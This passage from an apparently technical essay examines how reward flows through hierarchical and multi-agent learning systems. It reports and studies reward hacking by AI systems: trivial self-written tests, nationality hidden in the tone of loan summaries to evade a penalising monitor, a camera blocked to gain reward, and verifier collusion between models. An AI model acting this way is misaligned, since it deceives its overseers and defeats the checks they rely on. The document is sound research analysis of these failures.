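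An earlier method, HOCQ, passes information instead of payments. It learns how likely each subtask is to finish in each end state, then combines those probabilities with the parent's values when it chooses an action. The child's own estimates don't have to include the parent's values. Schultink and colleagues object that the parts of the system must share a lot of information, whereas EHQ's agents exchange only bids and subsidies. HOCQ's probabilities would not be fully reusable either, because they describe where the child finishes under its current policy, and that policy would differ between A and B.

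### Potentials from an abstract model

At the start of training, a parent's value estimates are mostly guesses, so the subtask rewards based on them are too. A designer can get better estimates earlier by solving a simplified version of the task. For a delivery robot, this might be a map that records which rooms connect and how far apart the doors are but leaves out the motor commands. The values of places on the map can serve as potentials for rewarding the robot's detailed movements. The robot can also learn the coarse and detailed versions at the same time and take its potentials from the coarse one.

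The effect of a mistake in the map depends on how the designer uses the map's values. Suppose the map shows the goal two moves beyond the upper door, but a new shelf has made the real distance nine. If the designer rewards Exit according to the map, Exit's total is $-4 - 2 = -6$ for the upper door and $-2 - 6 = -8$ for the other door, so it chooses the upper door. The trip then takes 13 moves instead of 8, and Exit never corrects the choice because its experience ends at the door.

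If the map's values are instead used as potentials for a learner that controls the whole trip, and the goal has a potential of zero, the mistake is temporary. The learner may try the upper door first, but the bonuses add up to the same total by either route, so the real costs eventually determine its choice. EHQ would also recover, because the parent would learn that the upper door is worth −9 and would move the subsidy to the lower door, which would get a subsidy of 3. Exit would then earn 1 by the lower door and −4 by the upper.

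Two recent methods use rewards of this form, although neither uses a hand-drawn map. In the 2025 message-passing method for teams of agents, the worker's reward amounts to its manager's ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the manager's value estimate as the potential. Over a long series of goals, the potentials cancel, leaving only the manager's rewards and a constant. Within a single goal, the potential of the final state remains and acts much like an EHQ subsidy, because the worker gets more reward for leaving its manager in a better position. Unlike EHQ's parent, the manager has nothing deducted from its own reward and receives no bid.

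S3 (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) derives its potential from a learned model of the worker. It gives the bonus to the manager and leaves the worker's reward unchanged. A bad prediction could therefore lead the manager to choose poor subgoals for a while, but it could not give the worker a false value to carry to another manager. The message-passing method does not keep the manager's estimates out of the worker's values. If a worker served two managers with different objectives and stored one set of values for both, those values would mix the two managers' estimates, as Exit's values mix two subsidies.

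## When a subsystem's plan looks like a preference

Someone watching a robot whose stored values mix two parents' rewards would see only what it does. A useless extra step could be a mistake, or it could serve a goal that only one part of the system has. A pair of online posts, the second titled *preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, examines this with a robot that moves blocks.

### The robot that turns on the radio

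The robot has to put block A into storage, but block B is in the way. The top level plans to grip A. The level below determines that B has to move first and passes the subgoal of gripping B to an even lower level. That level turns on the radio and then grips B. Control passes up and down the hierarchy while the robot moves B aside and releases it. The top level then issues "grip A" again, and the robot stores A.

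Everything except the music serves the task. To explain the music, the first post describes the program for gripping B. This program has a goal, a list of suggested plans, and a loop that tries plans until the robot meets the goal. The post gives two versions of it.

In one version, the robot's only goal is to hold B. It has two stored rules for achieving this, one by turning on the radio and the other by gripping B. The robot tries the radio, finds it still isn't holding B, and then grips B. The false rule might have come from an earlier trial in which the vibrations happened to shake B loose.

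In the other version, the goal is both to hold B and to achieve "enjoyment", and the stored rule is that the radio leads to enjoyment. This time no rule is false. The subsystem that grips B has a goal that the levels above it don't share, and playing music is a sensible step towards that goal.

The post concludes that the system in the first version has the goal of storing A and makes one error on the way. It finds no single right answer for the second version, where the goal could be storing A, playing music or some mixture. The part that grips B could even be a person following a manager's instructions, and that person's enjoyment would matter for its own sake. Other parts of the system may help settle the question. If a separate module reviews the whole program and keeps recommending that the enjoyment goal be deleted, that is a good reason to treat the music as noise.

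The second post considers how well the planner does its job, rather than whether the parts have interests of their own. The planner's stored rule is now that turning on the radio and then gripping B leads to a gripped block, which is true but wasteful. The planner is doing its job badly if a higher level counts the steps, but well if a higher level has the goal of keeping the radio on, even though no level passed that goal down. The post concludes that a subroutine's role is to achieve whatever goals its caller has.

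That rule gives conflicting results when two parents share a sub-learner. For example, pushing the box to the wall is good work for P1 but bad work for P2.

### A payment that outlives its parent

Neither post considers proposal rewards, but a proposal reward could also lead the robot to play the same music. Suppose a sub-learner grips B with probability 0.8, and can first turn on the radio, which takes one step and doesn't affect the grip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, gripping at once is worth 0.8 and turning on the radio first is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Another parent, "entertain the visitors", gives a reward of 1 whenever the sub-learner proposes turning on the radio. If that parent accounts for a share $p$ of the updates to this action's stored value, the value tends to $0.72 + p$, and the robot turns on the radio first once $p$ exceeds 0.08. If the designer then freezes the values and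 removes that parent, the robot keeps turning on the radio first, although nothing rewards it for doing so any more.

This robot has no false rule about what the radio does, and its subgoal doesn't include music. An engineer couldn't learn this by watching the robot, but could by running two checks inside the system. The first is to recalculate the radio's value from the training log, counting only rewards from the subgoal's own test. The second is to let the sub-learner practise gripping B, trying both plans, with no rewards from any parent.

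| Cause of the music | Recalculated value of the radio | After more practice |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule, learned from a coincidence | still high | music stops |
| A subgoal that includes enjoyment | still high | music continues |
| A leftover proposal reward | falls to 0.72 | music stops |

The first test works only if the log lists each reward separately, with its source. Q-learning needs only the sum, so a designer may never have recorded the individual rewards or their sources. A program with explicit rules, like the one in the posts, is easier to check because someone can find a false rule by reading them. A Q-value is a single number and contains no separate forecast of what the radio will do.

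A higher-level check may have approved even a leftover value. According to the second post, the check may have already found the wasted step and left it in place because it was too minor to fix or because it served some other goal.

### Subsystems that work against the whole

The robot loses one step because of the radio. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses conflicts that could do far more harm. The survey, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers agents that are part of the world they act on and are themselves made of parts. It uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping those parts from working against each other.

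In one example, an agent that aims to save the world spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it creates a sub-agent whose only goal is making money, the sub-agent might suggest plans that look purely commercial but would make more money by destroying the world.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that splitting a large problem into subgoals may be the only efficient way for an agent to solve it. They want each subgoal to "point back" to the main goal, so that a house-building agent's stair-builder cares about stairs only as parts of houses. But if the stair-builder had the whole goal, it would just be a second house-builder. Dayan and Hinton had a similar reason for hiding the larger task from sub-managers.

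It is hard to ask a subsystem to do X without asking it to convince the wider system that it is doing X. A parent that rewards a subsystem when it accepts the subsystem's proposals is rewarding it for being convincing. Eurisko did the same when it gave H59 credit for having its name in the list of discoverers.

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design entirely and for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. They are more worried about components that a system finds by searching many possibilities. A search for something that makes pizza might find a component whose goal is to knead dough, which would do well until kneading no longer helped make pizza. The box robot is one of the easier cases by this standard, because its designer can find P1's reward and move it. It would be harder if P1 had learned which proposals to reward.

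Demski and Garrabrant also published this part of their argument online as *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). In a comment on it, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that it seemed to assume sub-agents with long-term goals. He said a system could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. He gave the example of writing a post, when he tries only to make the post good and doesn't think about his wider goals, yet doesn't recheck every word. He suggested that this might be because rechecking every word would be a new strategy for him, which he would judge by his overall goals.

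This is a good reply to the example of the money-making agent, which is dangerous because it can look for drastic plans and has time to carry them out. But it doesn't help P2, which still loses most of its boxes even though the gripping subtask already ends after one attempt and allows only two actions. Restricting the sub-learner to familiar methods could make matters worse, because the rewards from P1 have made the push its most familiar method.

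Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked whether subsystem alignment covers every badly chosen target in engineering or only those that involve highly intelligent parts. One of nostalgebraist's own machine-learning models could only choose which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if something far more intelligent replaced it. Davidmanheim answered that the designer can't pass the full objective to the part, which is a problem however clever the part is. The box robot supports both points. It can't do much worse than leave a box on the floor because it has only two grips to choose from, but a sub-learner that just averages its rewards is enough to cause the failure.

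### Goodhart's law in context agents

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Hierarchical planning*, the essay about the shopper, applies the law to a design called a context agent. A context is a small model of the world with its own states and actions. Each action comes with a forecast of the states it leads to. The rule that the radio leads to a gripped block would be a false forecast.

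Rewards are not part of a context, so the agent can use one context with many different rewards. An action in one context sets the goal in another, and contexts can lead back to each other. If the shopper's bike light fails on the way to the store, the shopper now plans to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" with a different reward.

The worry in the essay is that an agent with the goal "do good things" would find the easiest act that qualifies as good, then kill anyone who might stop it. In a context agent, that goal might instead lead to a context for choosing a cause, and then to one for curing malaria, where the agent makes an ordinary plan. Each context offers only a limited set of options, so the agent never searches through every possible way to score well on "good".

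The essay accepts that this also rules out most of the unusually good options. One reader objected that this was a bit like telling the agent not to think creatively. The author replied that the agent could still choose an action such as "design a new solution", and that applying rewards only within their own context was a key feature.

The protection depends on contexts that already contain a lot of human common sense, such as buying groceries instead of robbing the neighbour. The essay also concedes that the learned rules that lead from an action to the next context can hide much optimisation.

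A context agent would have a clear advantage for the box robot. Its gripping context would store only how likely each grip is to succeed and would take its reward from whichever parent called it, so P1's rewards would not carry over to P2's calls. However, the agent would have to make a new plan at every call instead of looking up a stored value. The failure could also return through the rules that link contexts. If a designer trained those rules on rewards that included P1's, "get the box" might come to lead to a context for pushing boxes to the wall, whichever parent had chosen it.

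### Three names for the failure

The central failure may not be specification gaming. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a system to end up with an unintended goal. Specification gaming happens when the feedback is wrong, so the behaviour that scores best is one the designer doesn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal during training, and the system learns an unintended one and pursues it competently in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

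The sub-learner that keeps withdrawing its proposals is a plain case of specification gaming, because P1's reward makes stalling its best policy.

P2's lost boxes are harder to classify. When the sub-learner pushes a box for P2, it earns less than it could, so it isn't exploiting P2's reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit a faulty reward, from specification gaming at deployment, in which it exploits flaws in its assigned task. By these definitions, pushing a box under P1 could be reward hacking, but pushing one under P2 would be neither, because P2's task has no flaw to exploit.

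The robot's behaviour resembles goal misgeneralisation, but doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires correct feedback during training. P2's reward is correct, and the robot skilfully pushes boxes to the wall even though P2 has no use for this. But P1's reward made *b* the best action during training. A true case would not need that reward. Suppose every box in training stood by the wall, and the sub-learner earned reward only for holding boxes. It might learn to go to the wall and close its gripper, and then do the same when P2's box was in the middle of the room.

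An observer can't distinguish these cases from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where apples gave reward, monsters reduced it, and shields protected the agent but gave no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and collected fewer apples as a result. An observer might easily conclude that the agent had been rewarded for collecting shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

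Sometimes even the training records don't show whether a model misgeneralised or did what its feedback rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues thought this might be misgeneralisation, if the model had seen few harmful questions in training. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the model was doing what its feedback had rewarded.

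Their hypothetical coding system is closer to the case of a proposal reward. Programmers reward it for good changes to software, but it learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. This is misgeneralisation because the reward was for quality. If the programmers had rewarded every accepted change instead, the same goal would have followed directly from a badly chosen reward.

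The third possibility is a bookkeeping error, which fits best when P1's payment fairly reflects what P1 gains from a clear floor. In that case, no reward is wrong. The designer can protect P2 by recording P1's payment separately, without changing the payment, the update rule or the training data, but this would not stop the stalling.

Stalling is therefore specification gaming, while P2's losses when P1 is sensible are a bookkeeping error. If P1's reward is pointless, both descriptions apply, because the sub-learner games that reward and the shared record passes the result on to P2. The name matters because it suggests a remedy. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training against misgeneralisation, but for the box robot this only reduces P1's share of the calls and leaves P1's reward in the stored value.

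### Goals that survive a change of task

Old goals can also persist when every reward is correct. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. Some agents learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned two in sequence, with three million training steps per goal. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, usually in combinations the agent had never met, and recorded which one it reached first.

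The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent preferred in almost 90 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding near ties. Agents also kept earlier goals. For example, one that had learned to find a blue diamond and then a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

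Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training raises the current goal's total to a fixed level by adding to the values of its features. If the level is 2, all values start at 0, and both features take an equal share of each increase, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
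| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 1, so training on the cross adds only 0.5 to each of its features. The diamond keeps its value of 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The order matters only when the two goals share a feature, as Brown and Young also observed. In their fitted version, shapes generally counted for more than colours, and crosses counted the most.

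Across 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, the model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. The error was 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.153 for one that used all the goals but not their order. An agent's earlier training therefore helped to predict its choices, but the order of that training added little.

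These agents had less opportunity to unlearn an old goal than the box robot would. In the persistence experiments, the maze contained only the new goal during the second stage, so an agent never found out that blue diamonds no longer earned anything. P2's sub-learner does find out that *b* usually fails, as long as it keeps learning and sometimes tries *b*. Brown and Young also used only one kind of neural network, one training run for each sequence of goals, and a learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They left to future work methods that choose by stored action values, as the box robot does.

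## Language models rewarded for approved proposals

In the cases so far, rewarding a proposal was a mistake or a side effect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a training method that does it on purpose. An overseer scores each step a model takes by how useful it looks, and the step's later results don't affect the model's training. The overseer can be a person, a formula or another model. It acts as the parent goal, the model is the sub-learner, and the overseer's approval is a proposal reward.

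The method is for tasks in which a model's early steps can corrupt the later test of its success. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which a strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own.

### How MONA changes the objective

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

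The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected, discounted reward from every later step up to the last one, $T$. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In Q-learning, this would mean setting $\gamma$ to 0 and adding $r^A$ to $r$. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see where their early steps lead.

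Suppose a model has to write ten tests for a sorting program and then write the program. The overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the fraction of them it passes. The overseer is good at spotting wrong tests but poor at noticing that they cover too little. It gives 0.8 to a varied set of tests and 0.7 to a set that uses the same already sorted list in all ten. The model's best program passes 60 per cent of the varied tests, while a program that returns its input unchanged passes all of the easy ones.

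| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score | Reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Value of the first step under MONA | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 10% |

MONA encourages the model to choose varied tests instead of the easy ones that ordinary training favours. It still rewards the model when its program passes the tests, so the model learns to sort, but it does not apply that reward to the step in which the model chose the tests.

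To prevent the trick under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score the easy tests more than 0.4 below the varied ones, because the easy tests gain that much later. It would therefore need to know roughly how much the trick gains. Under MONA, the overseer only has to score the varied tests higher than the easy ones. But if it scored the easy tests at 0.81, the model would choose them under MONA too.

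Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, so it can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

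Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks they had built to contain multi-step hacks. In the two tasks with language models, both methods received the same rewards, so the results show the effect of cutting off later rewards. The experiments don't measure how often such hacks would arise in tasks that weren't built to contain them.

The first task was a fuller version of the sorting example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They acknowledged that this probably affected what it explored.

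After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times and writing code that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting problem, it tested the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

Two details of the rewards encouraged the hack. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code, so poor tests reduced the total reward only slightly in ordinary training. A penalty for long code also favoured trivial programs. MONA avoided the hack under the same conditions, but a different weighting might have narrowed the gap between MONA and ordinary training.

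In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only its summary. The researchers made nationality match the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1. The best possible average reward is therefore 1 with nationality and $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ without it. A second model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

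Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and rarely triggered the penalty. MONA scored lower, at about 0.4, as intended. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply, while MONA's didn't change.

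The penalty did not cause the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the agent still encoded it in the tone. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box the agent pushed into the hole earned a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. The overseer based its approval on the values of a policy that solved the task as intended, with one box. The agent that considered only the next step behaved as intended. Agents were more likely to block the camera when they considered more future steps.

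The researchers also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent hacked it 0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These rates come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

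MONA could also remove a hack the agent had already learned. When Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, MONA took about as many steps to train it to push in a single box as it took to train a new network. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

The researchers also tried a task in which two learners bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this, and even hinted at their limits in messages, but they never settled on it. Under both ordinary training and MONA, the bidders ended up competing normally, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

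### When the overseer is wrong

MONA trains a learner to value each step at $r^I + r^A$, so any error in the overseer's forecast becomes an error in that value. Later failures cannot correct the error because MONA doesn't use them to update the value of the step that caused them, so only the overseer can correct it, by changing its forecast.

The possible loss grows with the length of the task. Suppose the immediate reward is accurate, and the overseer's estimate of an action's later value is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. At worst, the overseer underrates the best action by $\varepsilon$ and overrates another by $\varepsilon$, so the learner can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ at each step and $2\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps. In the 50-step camera task, an error of 0.01 could reduce the total reward by up to 1, which is all the reward the intended behaviour receives. This is a worst case,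 since most errors are too small to change the choice or don't occur at every step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong forecasts by adding random noise to the approval in the camera task. With more noise, the agent that considered only the next step completed the task less reliably. Considering more future steps could restore its performance, and some settings gave good performance without hacking even with a lot of noise. But looking further ahead also brings back some of the incentive to hack, so a designer with a poor overseer has to accept either less reliable performance or a stronger incentive to hack.

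They also removed the approval altogether. The agent then had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it was better at avoiding hacking than an agent with very noisy approval.

The paper proves that if the approval equals the future value of the best policy for the environment's reward, MONA finds a best policy. But in the camera task, that policy blocks the camera, so an overseer that forecast this reward perfectly would approve the first step towards the hack, and MONA would train the agent to take it. The experiment avoided this because the approval came from the intended policy. The overseer therefore has to forecast what the designer values, even when the reward measures something else.

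For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on what happens after a step. They tested this kind of approval in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because that led the frozen model to the decisions that earned reward.

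This appears to conflict with the box example, where rewarding a successful grip instead of a proposal protected the second parent. The cases differ in how far the designer can trust the test of success. The box is either in the gripper or not, and proposing a grip doesn't change how the robot checks. In the loan and programming tasks, the model's first step changes what the later test measures. Rewarding results is safer when earlier steps can't corrupt the test. If they can, rewarding a forecast is safer, provided the overseer is reliable.

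The paper usually recommends that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. A more cautious overseer would approve only steps that it could follow up itself. A bolder one might consult a prediction market, in which traders bet on the outcome. But traders who noticed the coded nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the code without understanding it.

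In practice, the overseer will often be another trained model. Heath tested this with two small models that estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the result to too little training. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task may never have become skilled enough to block the camera.

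Even with a good overseer, MONA is unlikely to find a strategy that is excellent for reasons the overseer can't foresee, such as the famous move by the program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to leading Go players. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, where they prefer to monitor for hacking and correct it. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may no longer be able to check.

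### A model that changes overseers

MONA would fix only part of the central failure. The robot that earned 0.2 for every withdrawn proposal would stop stalling, because without later rewards withdrawing is worth 0.2 and gripping from above is worth 1.1. MONA would not help P2, because each grip already ends the subtask in one step. There are no later rewards to cut off, so the stored value of the push is still $0.2 + p$.

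P1's approval may accurately predict what serves P1's own goal and be wrong only when P2 relies on it. MONA depends on the overseer being right about the current task, and a model trained by one overseer will still reflect that overseer's view of what is useful when it is given its next task.

This is an inference, because each of the three main experiments used a single source of approval throughout. In the closest test, Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained agent's summaries to a frozen model that had not trained with it, and the frozen model made the loan decisions. With the MONA agent's summaries, the frozen model earned about half the reward that the agent earned when it made its own decisions. Some of the agent's skill therefore depended on how its two steps worked together.

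The same test gave a more worrying result for ordinary training. Early on, the frozen model earned nearly as much reward from the ordinary agent's summaries as the agent did, so their biased tone influenced a model that had no part in the training. The agent only later developed a code that worked better for its own decisions than for the frozen model's. A habit learned from one reward could therefore influence another decision-maker, although here both were judging the same kind of application by the same faulty standard.

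Cutting off later rewards might at least make it easier to change overseers when values are stored in a table. Each entry would be the sum of one step's immediate reward and its approval, so a designer who had stored the two separately could replace the old overseer's approval with the new one's. With ordinary Q-learning, approval for one step also spreads into the values of earlier steps, so it is harder to remove. A language model stores what it learns in shared weights instead of a table, and removing one overseer's influence would probably mean retraining it.

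A language model might instead learn to behave differently for each overseer, since it can read which one it is working for. How well it would keep these behaviors separate is an open question.

### Dividing reward between a planner and its helpers

Many recent systems use a planning model that splits a question into parts and delegates them to helper models. If both are trained, the planner could learn to write plans that the helpers can easily follow, or the helpers could learn to write reports that the planner readily accepts, whether or not this improves the final answer. How much reward these behaviors earn depends on how the designer divides reward among the models.

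The simplest protection is to train one model at a time. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes systems that train only the planner and freeze the model that carries out its plans. This also avoids attributing execution errors to the planner. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the helper to follow a frozen planner's plans, then trains the planner with the helper frozen. A frozen model can't learn to get its partner's approval, but the partner can still learn to exploit it, as happened with the loan summaries and the frozen decision-maker.

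Other systems train one model in both roles. In *PilotRL* (2025), training two separate models instead lowered performance by 5.63 per cent. The helper's ability to keep to the plan improved markedly in the first stage of training and only slightly after that. *PilotRL* also reports a temporary drop in reward, and suggests that the planner was adapting its plans to what the helper could do. That could be good planning, since the helper must be able to carry out the plan, but it could also lead to plans that are easy to follow and achieve less. A separate score for following the plan can't distinguish the two, so the reward for the whole task matters. Feudal learning's reward hiding can't distinguish them either.

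### Paying a planner to delegate

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which can coordinate up to 100 helpers, comes closer to rewarding proposals. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey, gives the planner's reward as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards running work in parallel, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards seeing that the helpers complete their work. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training. The helpers are frozen.

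Without the extra rewards, a planner that has never delegated may not discover that delegating can help. But the rewards also encourage it to delegate for its own sake. Suppose the planner answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent of the time when it splits the question up. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, any bonus above 0.1 for splitting gives the worse method more reward on average. Once the bonus has fallen to zero, the planner gets more reward by answering alone. Zhang calls needless splitting pseudo-parallelism and regards $r_{\text{finish}}$ and the shrinking weights as protections against it. However, Moonshot hasn't published how quickly the weights shrink, so outsiders can't check whether the planner has enough training afterwards to unlearn the habit.

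*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as coordinators, found that Kimi K2.5 ran more helpers at once than any other model tested, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number of helpers. Kimi's heavy use of helpers might reflect a preference for delegating left over from training, but *SwarmBench* didn't examine how training affected Kimi's behaviour. Its explanation is that the time saved depends on how well the planner structures the work.

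*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) rewards its planner only for the quality of the final result, adjusted for cost. To assign credit to each decision, the method tries several ways of splitting each question and several ways of organising the helpers for each split. If one split leads to results of 0.9 and 0.5 and another to 0.6 and 0.4, the first gets more credit because it averages 0.7 and the second 0.5. Within the first split, the better arrangement of helpers scores 0.2 above the average and the worse one 0.2 below. The planner gets no reward for a plan that only looks sensible, but it needs many complete attempts at every question.

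*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases credit on Shapley values, a method from game theory. A member's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result over every order in which the members could have joined the team. If the planner alone would earn 0.4, the helper alone nothing, and both together 1, the planner contributes 0.4 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Its share is the average, 0.7, and the helper gets the remaining 0.3. A helper whose reports never changed the result would get nothing, however persuasive they were. But a helper would still get credit for a report that misled the planner into an answer that happened to earn reward.

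### Helpers whose reports got worse

Dividing the reward equally has a measured drawback. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to act both as a main agent and as the helpers that search for it. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of difficult factual questions. In one version, every helper received the same credit as the whole team, so a helper earned credit for a misleading report whenever the main agent still found the right answer.

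In their own version, a separate judge labelled each report helpful, neutral or harmful. If $A$ is the team's credit, which is positive when an attempt does better than other attempts at the same question, a helper's credit depends on

$$g = \begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{helpful report}\\ A & \text{neutral report}\\ \min(A,0) & \text{harmful report}\end{cases}$$

The team's result therefore never causes a helpful report to be penalised or a harmful one to be rewarded. The judge knows the correct answer and sees the helper's evidence but not the main agent's final answer, so a helper can't get a better label just by convincing the main agent.

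| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Main agent only, helpers frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
| Both, with credit filtered by the judge | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

With shared credit, the proportion of helpful reports fell by about six percentage points from the starting model, and the proportion of harmful ones rose by about one. The filtered version did better on both measures, which is partly to be expected because the judge's labels guided its training. Accuracy is a fairer test, and the filtered version's accuracy was 2.49 points higher than shared credit's but only about one point higher than the starting model's.

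This is the closest measured case to a helper learning to win its planner's approval, but Wu and colleagues did not show that this happened. Noise in the training signal may have made the reports worse without making them more convincing. Accuracy also fell when the helpers were frozen and couldn't learn, so a fall in accuracy isn't enough to show that a helper has learned to win approval.

None of these works documents a planner or helper that learned to please the other without improving the result. Zhang describes in general terms a related failure called verifier collusion, in which a model and the similar model that checks its work drift together until the checker's approval means little, but doesn't report a measured case between a planner and its helpers. Such a case would also be hard to detect with most training methods. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two assign credit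 to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened if a message had been different.

Wu and colleagues' system would be a good place to test whether training lets more harmful reports pass review. Before a report reaches the main agent, the same underlying model checks whether it answers the request and has enough evidence. An experimenter could record how many harmful reports pass this check as training continues, then give the same reports to a checker from before training. If the trained checker accepted many more of them than the old one, the checker would have changed along with the helpers. If both accepted more than the old checker did at the start of training, the helpers would have become more convincing without becoming more accurate.
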